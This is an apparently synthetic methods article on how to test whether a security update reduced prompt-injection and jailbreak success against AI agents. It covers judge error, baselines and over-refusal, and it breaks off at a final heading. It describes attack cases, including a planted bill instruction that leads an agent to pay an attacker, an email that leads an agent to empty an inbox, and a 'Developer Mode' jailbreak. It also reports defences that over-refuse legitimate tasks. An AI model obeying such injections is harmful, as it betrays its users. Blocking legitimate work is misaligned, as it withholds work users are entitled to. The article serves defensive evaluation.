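# Before-and-after tests of security updates: how to judge whether a new rule or policy improved a defence

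## What a before-and-after test of a security update measures

A before-and-after test of a security update compares how often attacks on an AI system succeed under its old protective rules and under its new ones. Developers run these tests when they change the instructions, filters or stored policies that defend the system, and they usually treat a fall in successful attacks as evidence that the change worked. When Anthropic attacked Claude for Chrome, its agent for operating a web browser, with 123 test cases, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. After the company added protections, 11.2% did. The programmer Willison (2025), who quoted both figures on his blog, thought 11.2% was "still a catastrophic failure rate". His criticism concerns the remaining risk. Whether the protections caused the fall is a separate question, and it is harder to answer than it may appear from the two percentages.

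### Agents, attacks and the attack success rate

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as opening files, sending email and moving money. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) call this software the harness in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*. The harness selects the information the model receives at each step, and either turns the model's output into an action or blocks it. A defender who controls the harness can therefore change the rules without changing the model. An episode is one complete run of an agent on one task, and its trajectory is the record of the agent's actions and the result of each.

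In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, show a record of an agent's actions in AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks with planted attacks. A user asks the agent to pay a bill. The bill file contains a message, signed with the user's name, that asks for a transfer to an unfamiliar account with the name of the user's music streaming service included. The agent searches the account history, finds the subscription, sends $50 to the attacker and then reports that the bill seems to be mostly empty.

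In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words a request so that the model ignores its restrictions. In one version, the user asks the model to play a character in a fictional "Developer Mode" with no content rules.

A judge, which can be a person, a program or another model, decides whether an attack worked. For the bill, a program can check the account, but for a jailbreak, a reader has to decide whether the answer gave the harmful help. The attack success rate (ASR) is either the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful or the share of attacker goals that it counts as achieved. The two can differ greatly because an attacker may try for a single goal many times, so anyone who reports an ASR has to say which one they mean.

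### How defenders change the rules

The simplest update is a rule that a person writes after looking at a failure. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* describes one of Anthropic's tests, in which a fake email asked the agent to delete all messages "for security reasons" and the agent emptied the inbox. Anthropic's protections included rules simple enough for anyone to write: the user must confirm purchases and other high-risk actions, and the agent may not visit financial sites or pirated content.

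A developer can also retrain a model. This is often a classifier that filters what goes into the agent and blocks what looks like an attack, but it can also be the agent's own model. For example, after a new class of prompt injections was discovered, OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas browser with a model newly trained against attacks and stronger safeguards around it. Le and colleagues object that such training is expensive to repeat whenever a new family of attacks appears or the developer swaps the underlying model.

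Finally, the system can derive rules from its own failures, as in Self-Evolving Defense (SED), which Le and colleagues published in September 2026. SED stores everything it learns in a library of written policies and never changes the model's weights.

When a request arrives, a retriever compares it with the text of the stored policies and picks up to three close matches, at most two of them from any one family of related rules. It adds the more general rule above each match and puts the whole set into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the request. The agent then runs the episode and cannot alter the library while doing so. A judge (in the experiments, the same base model in a separate call) reads the full trajectory and decides whether the agent did something harmful. SED stores nothing unless the judge finds harm, in which case the judge adds a diagnosis,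 SED files the episode, and a further model call drafts up to three policies that would have prevented the failure. An organizer merges each draft with an existing policy, groups it with related ones under a general rule, or adds it as new. Later episodes use the updated library. SED also rewrites any policy with a success rate below 40% after at least five retrievals.

One of the stored failures began with a Developer Mode request for a persuasive reply claiming that fraud had decided the 2020 US election. The retriever supplied no policy, and the agent complied. The library now has a policy against this trick, with a scope (requests to adopt an unrestricted fictional mode), a list of signs to look for, a list of responses and a note on the harm. SED's log records 303 retrievals of the policy and 289 successes, about 95%. Nobody can tell from the log how many of those 303 episodes would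 have ended just as well without the policy, so the success rate doesn't prove that it works.

Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, report that SED's released code for AgentDojo uses the benchmark's own checker rather than SED's judge to decide which episodes to store. A deployed agent has no such checker, so they restored SED's judge for this decision in their own experiments.

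*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a memory of rules built from past jailbreaks, similar to SED's. HARD, a related system built by Ruan and colleagues, works in batches. It collects episodes under attack, picks out those in which the agent did harm or failed at its task, traces each failure to the responsible part of the harness, and has a language model rewrite that part with as little change as possible. HARD can learn from failed tasks as well as successful attacks, whereas SED stores only harmful episodes.

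A hand-written rule or a retrained filter has a release date that separates the old version from the new one. SED rewrites itself, and its library can change after any episode that the judge labels harmful, so the tester has to choose when to save a copy and treat that copy as the new version.

### The question behind the two numbers

In an invented example, a company runs an office assistant that reads mail, keeps calendars and sends files. Its security team has 20 injected instructions, such as one to forward the latest invoices to an outside address, and 20 ordinary user tasks, such as summarising the morning's mail. Planting each instruction in each task in turn gives 400 episodes, each counted as one attempt. Under the old rules 120 attacks succeed, an attack success rate (ASR) of 30%. The team then changes the rules in response to attacks that got through, and under the new rules 48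 succeed, an ASR of 12%. The ASR has fallen by 18 percentage points, a relative reduction of 60%.

What the team wants to know is how often attacks would succeed with the new rules compared with the old, all else equal. For any one episode, let p_old be the probability that the attack succeeds under the old rules and p_new the probability under the new ones. The effect of the update is then

Δ = the average of (p_new − p_old) over the attacks that matter to the team.

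This must be stated in probabilities because the same episode can end differently on two runs. Noor and Jiang saw such differences even at temperature 0, the setting that should remove the randomness from a model's choice of words. The team's result, 48/400 − 120/400 = −0.18, is an estimate of Δ. Because Δ is an average, it can fall well below zero even if some attacks succeed more often under the new rules.

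Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use the example of a clinical trial to show the difference between an estimate and the quantity being estimated. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If the 65% is survival at two years and the 40% is survival at three, the comparison is worthless, and adding patients won't fix it. They write that no reasonable medical study would do this, but they find similar mismatches in well-cited studies of jailbreaks.

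They also distinguish three kinds of claim that people base on such a pair of numbers. The claim that fewer of the assistant's 400 episodes ended in a successful attack is a description, and it follows directly from the judge's verdicts. The claim that other attacks from the same population would also succeed less often is an inference. The claim that the assistant is safer now is an evaluation, which depends on whether the ASR captures what the company means by safe, much as a verdict on a medicine depends on side effects as well as survival.

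### Why measurements from different times mislead

Suppose the 30% dates from March and the 12% from May. Comparing them uses an old design with a bad reputation. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley (1963) wrote it as O₁ X O₂, meaning observe a group, apply the treatment X, and observe the group again. They introduced it as a "bad example" because many things besides X can produce a difference between the two observations, though they allowed that it was worth doing where nothing better was possible.

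Outside events are the most obvious of these, and Campbell and Stanley called them "history". Their example is a 1940 classroom study in which students read Nazi propaganda. France fell during the study, and that probably changed the students' attitudes more than the reading did. (They concede in a footnote that the study's actual design was somewhat better than O₁ X O₂.) For the office assistant, the event might be the supplier replacing the underlying model between March and May. If the new model is harder to fool, the improvement would be wrongly credited to the rules.

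The choice of model can change the result considerably. Anthropic published attack success rates for four of its models in browser use, each tested without safeguards, with the old safeguards and with improved ones. Without safeguards, 13.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 and 8.0% against Claude Opus 4.5. That difference of 5.8 percentage points is larger than the effect of the old safeguards, which lowered the rate by at most 3.1 points for any of the four models. It is more useful to compare safeguards on the same model. For Opus 4.5, the rate was 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones.

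Both the test and the model changed between the 23.6% from the first tests of Claude for Chrome and that 1.4%, so the safeguards alone may not explain the difference. The earlier figure comes from 123 test cases, and the later one from an automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* later reported rates between zero and 0.3% for several newer models with safeguards. Together, these figures show that the product resists Anthropic's current attacks far better than it once did, but they don't isolate the effect of any single update.

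The measuring instrument can also change between the two tests. Campbell and Stanley give the example of graders whose standards drift from one batch of essays to the next, and suggest shuffling the batches together so that the graders cannot know which came first. A language model used as a judge can drift in the same way if someone edits its prompt or the supplier updates the model. Its verdicts can be inconsistent even without such changes. Le and colleagues show two patches for the same fault in Django, a web framework, one written by an agent with SED and the other by an agent without it. Both patches write similar details to a log. The judge marked the unprotected agent's patch as vulnerable because outsiders might read the log, but passed the other because normally only developers would read it. This counts as one fewer successful attack with SED, although the two patches hardly differ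 in substance.

The selection of extreme cases is another problem, and it is harder to see. Schools often pick pupils for remedial teaching because they scored badly on a test. Some of those pupils were weak and some were unlucky that day, so the group will do better on average on a second test whether or not the teaching helped. In Campbell and Stanley's made-up data, the mean score is 10 and the correlation between the two tests is 0.5. Pupils who scored 7 on the first test average 8.5 on the second, with no teaching.

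Security teams do something similar when they retest only the attacks that got through. If, under the old rules, 80 of the assistant's 400 episodes always end in a successful attack, another 80 do so half the time, and the remaining 240 never do, a run of all 400 will yield about 120 successes, with 80 from the first group and about 40 from the second. If the team reruns just those 120 without changing anything, it should expect about 100 successes, because only half of the 40 from the second group will succeed again. The ASR on the chosen episodes would drop from 100% to about 83% with no change to the defence. A rerun of all 400 would still give about 30%, because about 20 attacks that failed the first time would now succeed.

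Campbell and Stanley thought the before-and-after design acceptable for much laboratory work in physics, where experimenters can shut out nearly all outside influences. They did not expect that much control in a school, and nobody can return pupils to their state before a lesson. But a security team that has kept a copy of its old rules can restore them and run both versions in the same week, on the same model, with the same judge and the same 400 episodes. If the office assistant's team does this and again records 120 successes under the old rules and 48 under the new, the success rate is 18 percentage points lower under the new rules.

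## Defining and scoring attack success in the same way for both versions

The office assistant's team counted episodes and found that attacks succeeded in 120 of 400 under the old rules and 48 of 400 under the new. It could have counted injected instructions instead, treating an instruction as achieved if it worked in at least one of the 20 tasks. The 48 successes might then come from three instructions that work in most tasks, a rate of 15%, or from all 20 instructions working two or three times each, a rate of 100%. Under the old rules, the rate could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. Counting instructions could therefore show an improvement, no change or a deterioration, depending on how the successes are spread across them.

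### What has to match

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the probability that an ASR estimates depends on the attack goals, the conditions of the attack (what the attacker knows, how the system is set up) and the criterion for success. It also depends on aggregation, the rule that turns the results of several attempts into one verdict on a goal. Two ASRs support a conclusion about safety only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each ASR measures its probability validly. Comparing ten attempts with one, or using a judge that misreads the new version's replies, is enough on its own to invalidate the comparison.

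Test conditions can substantially change the attack success rate (ASR). In *DUMA-Bench*, Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on a set of security tasks, first with the agent working alone and then with a simulated user who talked to it and could sometimes act on the system. The ASR was 26.9% without the user and 41.1% with one. A team that tested its old rules with a simulated user and its new rules without one could see the ASR fall by 14 percentage points even if the new rules made no difference.

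The system prompt is another condition. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports trials of Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, in which no attack succeeded under the default prompt, but the transcripts often showed the agent putting off financial actions because details were missing. This delay stops a planted transfer even if the agent has noticed nothing wrong with it. The experimenters therefore used a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. An update that makes an agent ask more questions could likewise reduce attack success to zero in any test where nobody answers them.

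### Attempts and aggregation

Chouldechova and colleagues found the clearest mismatch in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. Generation Exploitation keeps the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues, who invented Generation Exploitation, reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.89 for it and 0.31 for GCG.

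For each request, Generation Exploitation drew 8 responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge ruled on that one. GCG got a single response per request. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each response, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The two methods' success rates therefore can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test would have given GCG 392 tries too, using the strings it produces during its search.

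They then repeated the experiment with 49 responses per request under every setting. On the 13B model, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all settings, except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 kept increasing with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became slightly less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

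An attacker may not need a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another study, sent them unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at temperature 2.0, and reached an ASR of 0.83. The best of that study's 17 jailbreak methods had scored 0.88 on the same model, and most had scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but repeating the unaltered requests did about as well as the best method and better than most.

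The general formula for k independent attempts, each with probability p, is

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A company that allowed ten attempts per goal before its update and one attempt after it would report a fall from 40% to 5%, even though its defence had not changed.

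Giving both versions the same number of attempts removes this error, but the number chosen still affects the result. Suppose that under the old rules 5% of goals always succeed and the rest never do, while under the new rules every goal has a 4% chance of success on each attempt. The ASR falls from 5% to 4% for single attempts but rises from 5% to about 34% for ten attempts. Whether the update helped depends on whether attackers can try again, so a team that expects persistent attackers should report both figures.

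If the team has saved the result of every attempt, it can later score both versions over the same number of attempts. When an agent withstood c of n recorded runs, Aleksandrov and colleagues estimate its chance of withstanding k attempts in a row as C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. One minus this is the chance of at least one successful attack. For a goal that succeeded in two of ten runs, the chance within five attempts is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. A team that saved only whether the goal was achieved within ten attempts cannot calculate the chance for fewer attempts.

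Metrics with the same name can measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues found "Top-1" used both for the share of goals that at least one attack in a set achieves and for the success rate of the best single attack across all goals. If ten attacks each work on a different tenth of the goals, the first measure is 100% and the second is 10%.

### Writing the success criterion

A judge can only be accurate relative to a definition of success, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies seldom give one. The 160 requests above were supposed to break the usage policies of large AI providers, but one asks for tips on adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests under "Political Activities", would be borderline for seven and would be clearly acceptable for two. On a test like this,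 an update could improve its score by making the system refuse harmless questions.

Attacks on agents are usually difficult to score when they only partly work. In AgentDojo, an agent that tries to send money to the attacker but gets the account number wrong has not achieved the attacker's goal. *Render Before Reading* uses "strict success" for attacks that achieve the goal, and also reports a relaxed measure that counts attempts to carry out the harmful action. The strict measure better reflects the damage done, while the relaxed one better reflects how easily the agent is fooled. I can see a case for either, but an update that only makes the agent clumsier would look good only on the strict measure.

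The criterion also determines what the judge has to examine. Aleksandrov and colleagues use a program to replay the agent's recorded actions and check the state of the system, such as the refund log. But an agent can refuse an unauthorised refund and still reveal a customer's private data in its reply, which leaves no trace in the log. For such cases, a language model reads the conversation. The office assistant needs both checks, because a program can search the outbox for the invoices but cannot detect a reply that paraphrases their contents.

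### Faulty checkers

A scoring program is consistent, but its results may be wrong. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found serious faults in public agent benchmarks. In Agent Security Bench, an agent chooses tools for each part of a task, and the benchmark then adds the attacker's tool even if the agent didn't choose it. Any use of that tool counts as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let an undefended agent choose freely from a list that still included the attacker's tools, its ASR fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. Few updates could lower the ASR that much, and this drop came from changing the benchmark, with no change to the defence.

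AgentDojo had faults in how it measured whether agents completed their tasks. Some planted instructions overwrote information that the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill, which made the task impossible. In another task, the agent had to send someone a summary of an article, and the checker required exactly one new message in that person's inbox, so any extra message counted as a failure. Fixing such faults raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 60.87% to 72.19%.

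A fault present in both arms does not cancel out if the two versions trigger it at different rates. For example, an update that made the agent send a short warning along with the summary would fail the inbox check every time.

*SecOPD* (2026), which describes a way of training models to resist prompt injection, examines 46 mathematics problems that the original model answered correctly but the trained model was marked wrong on. In 12 cases the trained model's answer was correct, but the checker could not extract it or rejected its format. Only four were reasoning errors. In 20 others the final answer switched to an unrelated problem, and in the remaining ten the model didn't finish its answer properly. About a quarter of the apparent losses were therefore marking errors that appeared only after the update.

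### How judge errors change the result

Let a be the true attack success rate, as the written criterion defines it. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successful. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successful. Successful attacks make up a fraction a of the episodes and contribute TPR × a to the measured rate. Failed attacks make up the remaining 1 − a and contribute FPR × (1 − a). On average, therefore,

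expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true attack success rate (ASR), 0.5. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected measured ASRs are 0.60 and 0.46. Those figures imply that the judge correctly flags 90% of successful attacks on the first system and 76% on the second, and wrongly counts 30% and 16% of failed attacks as successes. If these systems were the old and new versions of a defence, the update would appear to cut the ASR by 14 percentage points even though the true rate had not changed.

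If the judge errs at the same rates in both arms, subtracting one equation from the other gives

expected change in ASR = (TPR − FPR) × (a_new − a_old).

If a judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.90 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.30 on both versions, a real fall of 30 percentage points in the attack success rate would appear as 18. The direction of the change is still right as long as TPR exceeds FPR. If the error rates differ between versions, even the direction can be wrong. A mediocre judge with the same error rates on both versions can therefore be safer for a before-and-after test than a better judge whose error rates differ.

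An update can easily change how the judge errs, because it changes what the judge reads. In one jailbreak benchmark, the measured ASR fell as responses grew longer, and Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge's errors vary with length. They also cite a safe behaviour specific to Claude 2.1 that two judges often mistook for harm. After a rule change, the office assistant might name the attacker's address when it refuses to forward the invoices, and a checker that searches for the address would record a successful attack. Drawing on a large attack-and-defence competition, Jain reports in *Securing Agents in the Wild* that keyword matching and simple model judges often mistake safe refusals for successful attacks. A judge may also make the opposite error and record a refusal when the assistant apologises but then summarises the invoices for the attacker.

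The choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a jailbreak's attack success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes that a reported attack success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack, though its experiments used only small models.

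A judge can have high overall accuracy and still raise many false alarms. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judging methods against human labels. One dataset had 330 responses, of which people considered 73 successful jailbreaks. The judge from JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak benchmark, was 85.5% accurate on this dataset, but its other published scores imply that 30 of the 85 responses it flagged were false alarms. Methods that split the decision into parts did better than those that asked for a single verdict. The best of them, JADES, breaks the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. On the same dataset, it wrongly flagged 3.9% of the responses that people did not consider successful jailbreaks.

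Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, are more pessimistic. They collected human labels for 6,642 responses to several attacks on four models, and found that the accuracy of common judges often fell close to chance when the attack or the model changed. The sample was hard to judge because it included only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. The result therefore doesn't measure a judge's accuracy on ordinary test episodes, where most attacks end in an obvious refusal. It is still a good reason not to assume that a judge validated on the old version will work on the new one.

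Repeated attempts make it more likely that a false positive will be recorded as a successful attack. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses and the attacker makes 50 independent attempts, a system that never does anything harmful has a 64% chance of a recorded success on each goal. Schwinn and colleagues found that this inflates the measured success of attacks that rely on heavy sampling. A team should therefore estimate the judge's error rate on single attempts, before combining them into a result for each goal.

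### Correcting for judge error

Solving the equation for a gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the two systems above, it gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 and (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, so the apparent difference between them disappears.

The TPR and FPR are themselves estimates from a calibration sample, episodes that people have labelled by hand and the judge has also scored. Suppose the office assistant's judge wrongly flags two of 50 failed attacks, an FPR of 4%, and has a TPR of 90%. The correction then lowers the measured 12% to about 9%. But two errors in 50 are compatible with a true FPR anywhere between roughly 0.5% and 14%. At the low end the corrected rate is nearly 13%, and at the high end it is negative.

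*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the corrected rate between 0 and 1 and gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the calibration sample. If a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 reports a rate of 30%, an interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 labelled examples, however many episodes the judge has scored. (The corrected rate is zero, since false positives alone would produce the 30%.) The paper's formula also shows that when true success is rare, errors in the FPR matter far more than errors in the TPR, so most of the labels should go to failed attacks.

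*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction, which divides by TPR − FPR, becomes unstable when this difference is small. It also notes that using one calibration sample for several models assumes that the judge has the same error rates on all of them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had to make a similar assumption when it applied error rates from comparisons involving AI-written reviews to pairs of human reviews, and called it "plausible but untested". The assumption is less plausible for a security update, because the update may have changed the wording that the judge relies on, so each arm needs its own calibration sample.

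Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction: they multiply the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged attacks that really succeeded. This ignores successful attacks that the judge missed. A team also cannot reuse the old version's precision for the new version, because precision falls as real successes become rarer. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% has a precision of 89% when 30% of attacks succeed, but only 61% when 8% do.

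### A scoring procedure

The team should write down what counts as a successful attack before it runs either version. For the invoice instruction, it might count any email to the planted address that contains an invoice or its contents, but not an unsent draft. Some cases will still be unclear, and the team should settle them without knowing which version produced them and apply each decision to both versions.

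It then runs both versions and keeps the full transcripts, not just the verdicts, so that they can be rescored if the judge later changes. One judge scores all 800 transcripts in random order, with its model, prompt and settings fixed. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) similarly applies one scoring procedure to the saved logs of 13 models. The judge should preferably not be the model that wrote the new rules.

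Before scoring, the team removes dates, version numbers and the text of the rules to hide from the judge which version it is reading. The judge may still be able to tell, because new rules often give an assistant recognisable phrases. If the criterion concerns only actions, the team can show the judge the actions without the assistant's prose.

Next, people check a sample from each arm by hand, again without knowing the version. The sample must include episodes that the judge passed as safe, because those are where missed attacks would be. Suppose the judge is a language model and it produced the counts of 120 and 48. Under the old rules, people check 60 of the 120 flagged episodes and confirm 57, then check 70 of the other 280 and find one missed attack. Scaled up, that makes 114 + 4 = 118 real successes, or 29.5%. Under the new rules, they check all 48 flagged episodes and confirm 42, then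 check 88 of the other 352 and find three missed attacks. Scaled up, that makes 42 + 12 = 54 real successes, or 13.5%. The success rate therefore fell by 16 points, compared with 18 by the judge's counts, and the judge's TPR dropped from about 97% to 78%. Since each missed attack in the sample stands for four, finding one more or one fewer would change the 16-point result by one point.

Timeouts and errors also need a rule. If 40 of the 400 episodes under the new rules time out, the ASR is 12% if the team counts them as failed attacks, 13.3% if it drops them, and 22% if it counts them as successful attacks. A sensible rule is to rerun episodes that failed for outside reasons, such as a network fault, and keep those in which the agent itself ran out of time. In the episodes it keeps, the team counts the task as failed and scores the attack by what the agent had done up to then. Both versions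 must also run under the same limits. In *SecOPD*'s tests on AgentDojo, the final defended model could handle up to 32,768 tokens (units of text) at once, but the undefended model could handle only 16,384, which might affect how many tasks or attacks each could finish.

### Utility and over-refusal

An agent that does nothing has an ASR of zero. For this reason, Bhagwatkar and colleagues report two other figures beside the ASR. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack, and utility under attack is the share it completes when there is one. Their results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, rounded to whole percentages, include these:

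| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| Detector for prompt injections | 41% | 21% | 8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 86% | 67% | 28% |
| Sanitizer (a model that removes planted instructions) | 74% | 69% | 0% |

The detector has a much lower ASR than repeating the request, but it also halves the work the agent gets done, which may account for some of its security. On another benchmark, the same kind of detector reduced the ASR to zero but cut benign utility from 52% to 7%. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that crude refusals can lower the ASR on existing benchmarks and create a false sense of security.

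Utility under attack and ASR can both be high, because an agent may summarise the morning's mail as the user asked and also forward the invoices as the attacker intended. The share of episodes in which the agent completed the user's task and the attack failed is therefore worth reporting, since that is the outcome the user wants.

Over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests, should be counted separately, because a fall in benign utility may have other causes. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that the agent failed more often with the Sanitizer, and attributed two to the Sanitizer and seven to ordinary mistakes by the agent. Ordinary tasks may also not reveal over-refusal, because nothing in them resembles an attack. The office assistant's team could add 20 legitimate requests that resemble attacks, such as a user asking it to send the latest invoices to the company's outside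 accountant, and run them under both sets of rules. The team should decide beforehand how many extra refusals it would accept for a given fall in the ASR, because it will be harder to judge that fairly after seeing that the ASR is 12%.

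## Choosing what to compare the updated defence with

The office assistant's team could reuse the 30% figure for the old rules from its March report, or test the old rules again alongside the new ones. Retesting doubles the work, but it is worthwhile because a stored figure can be out of date even if nobody has knowingly changed anything.

### Running the old version again

Noor and Jiang ran the same condition twice and got different results. They were measuring how often an agent completed five legitimate requests after SED, the defence that writes its own policies, had learned an over-broad rule from a planted attack. Each batch repeated the five requests ten times, for 50 attempts. The agent completed 18 (36%) in one batch and 26 (52%) in another, with the same model at temperature 0. Noor and Jiang attributed the difference to variation in the service that hosted the model. It could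 also be chance, since there were so few attempts and the 95% confidence intervals (24–50% and 38–65%) overlap.

The second batch also included two ways of narrowing the rule. One gave SED a similar but harmless episode to look at while it wrote the policy, and the agent then completed 82% of the requests. That is 30 percentage points above the 52% baseline from the same batch, but it would have been 46 points above the 36% baseline from the other batch. Noor and Jiang therefore compared each fix only with the baseline from its own batch.

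A baseline from the same batch removes whatever else differed between batches, including causes that nobody thought of, but reducing the effect of chance still takes more runs. To get the full benefit, the office assistant's team should run each of the 400 episodes under both versions back to back, picking at random which goes first, rather than run all the old episodes on Monday and all the new ones on Thursday. Every run has to start from the same copy of the mailbox, or a file that the assistant deleted under one version will be missing under the other. If the defence learns, the team also has to restore its stored policies before each run.

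The March figure is still useful. If the old rules now let through 20% of attacks instead of 30%, the team knows that something other than the rules has changed since March and can look for it.

An older baseline may be good enough when the effect is very large. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) describe a defence that checks every tool call against rules about who may see which data and how far the agent may trust what it has read. When a call breaks the rules, APPA suggests permitted ways to finish the task. It also lets the agent read untrusted material in a separate branch that cannot affect the main conversation. With both features, an agent completed 88% of its tasks. Without the branches it completed 56.5%, and without the suggestions 35%. Kravchenko and colleagues note that they ran the full version earlier than the two reduced ones. The full version had scored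 87% and 89% under two different prompts, so drift alone is unlikely to explain drops of 30 or 50 points, though a five-point drop measured this way would have been very weak evidence that the missing feature mattered.

### Retesting only known failures

When the team in the earlier example reran only the attacks that had succeeded before, most succeeded again, because some attacks always succeeded. The false improvement is much larger if every attack has the same 30% chance of success. The first run of 400 episodes then yields about 120 successes. If the team reruns those 120 under the same rules, about 36 will succeed and 84 will fail, so 70% of them will appear fixed.

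Suppose the new rules cut an attack's chance of success from 30% to 12%. About 14 of the 120 attacks will then succeed and 106 will fail. The team could truthfully say that the update stops 88% of known attacks, but 70% would have failed without it.

The general result is simple. If the chance of success varies between episodes with mean m and variance v, attacks that succeeded once will succeed on a rerun at an average rate of

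m + v/m.

If the chances are identical, v is zero and the rate falls all the way from 100% to m. In the earlier example, m was 0.3 and v was 0.16, which gives a rate of 83%. The team can learn m but not v from one run under the old rules, so it can't work out how much of the fall to subtract.

The team can find out by running the same 120 attacks against the old rules again. In this example, about 36 would succeed under the old rules and 14 under the new ones, which is a fair comparison for those attacks. But the sample is still skewed, because attacks that succeeded once are more likely on average to succeed than the rest, and it leaves out any attack that failed under the old rules but works under the new ones. Running all 400 attacks under both versions avoids both problems. A list of attacks that got through before is still useful for checking that a particular hole is closed, provided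 the team runs each one several times.

### Is the attack working at all?

The old rules are the main comparison, but other arms can rule out explanations that the old rules cannot. These are invented results for the office assistant, all on the same model and the same 400 episodes:

| Arm | Successful attacks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 200 (50%) | Do the attacks work? |
| Old rules | 120 (30%) | What does the update replace? |
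| Old rules, second run | 128 (32%) | How far apart are two identical versions? |
| Sham update | 100 (25%) | Does any added text help? |
| Old rules plus plain guard | 88 (22%) | Could the model catch the attacks without new rules? |
| New rules | 48 (12%) | What does the update achieve? |

The arm without rules matters most when few attacks succeed against a defence. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests because GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, followed none of the planted instructions in 160 undefended episodes. They tried five families of attack in another 60 episodes, with the same result. Any defence would have had a perfect score on AgentDojo. For a similar reason, Le and colleagues left two of their three models out of one comparison. Attacks from the older benchmarks seldom worked on those models even without a defence.

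For APPA, Kravchenko and colleagues built their own test, Bench-Corp, with 20 office tasks such as sending a merger brief only to people entitled to see it. No attack succeeded in 600 episodes with APPA. In matched controls without the protection, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 30% and 39.5%, depending on the model and the control, so APPA stopped attacks that could otherwise succeed. The agent completed 88% to 90% of the tasks with APPA, against 90% to 92.5% in the controls, so APPA did not block attacks by stopping the agent from working. However, Kravchenko and colleagues designed the tasks around the mechanisms that APPA provides, and the controls do not show that the attacks resemble those a company will face.

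The APPA evaluation also used AgentThreatBench, a public test written by other people. With an ordinary prompt and a DeepSeek model, only three of 120 attacks succeeded against one of the two unprotected controls, so APPA's zero in that setting is weak evidence. With a prompt that encouraged the agent to follow instructions it found in its material, 83 of 120 succeeded against the same control and still none against APPA. That is much stronger evidence, but it applies to an agent whose prompt made it easier to fool.

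The two unprotected controls sometimes gave different results. With a Gemini model and the second prompt, 48 of 120 attacks succeeded against one control and 75 against the other. Undefended agents can therefore give different baselines, so a control should have the same tools, prompts and surrounding software as the defended agent, with only the protection switched off.

Testing the agent without a defence also identifies tasks that it cannot do anyway. Noor and Jiang found that one model failed to add several users to a channel at once even when SED had no stored policies. They left such tasks out of that model's results instead of counting the failures as over-refusal.

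The right baseline for an update is the defence as it was before the update, rather than no defence. The office assistant's rules as a whole account for the fall from 50% to 12%, but the update accounts only for the fall from 30% to 12%. Noor and Jiang's main control was similarly a copy of SED that had already learned from one ordinary attack. Comparing against an empty memory would have mixed the effect of the one bad lesson with the effect of having any memory at all.

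### Running the old rules against themselves

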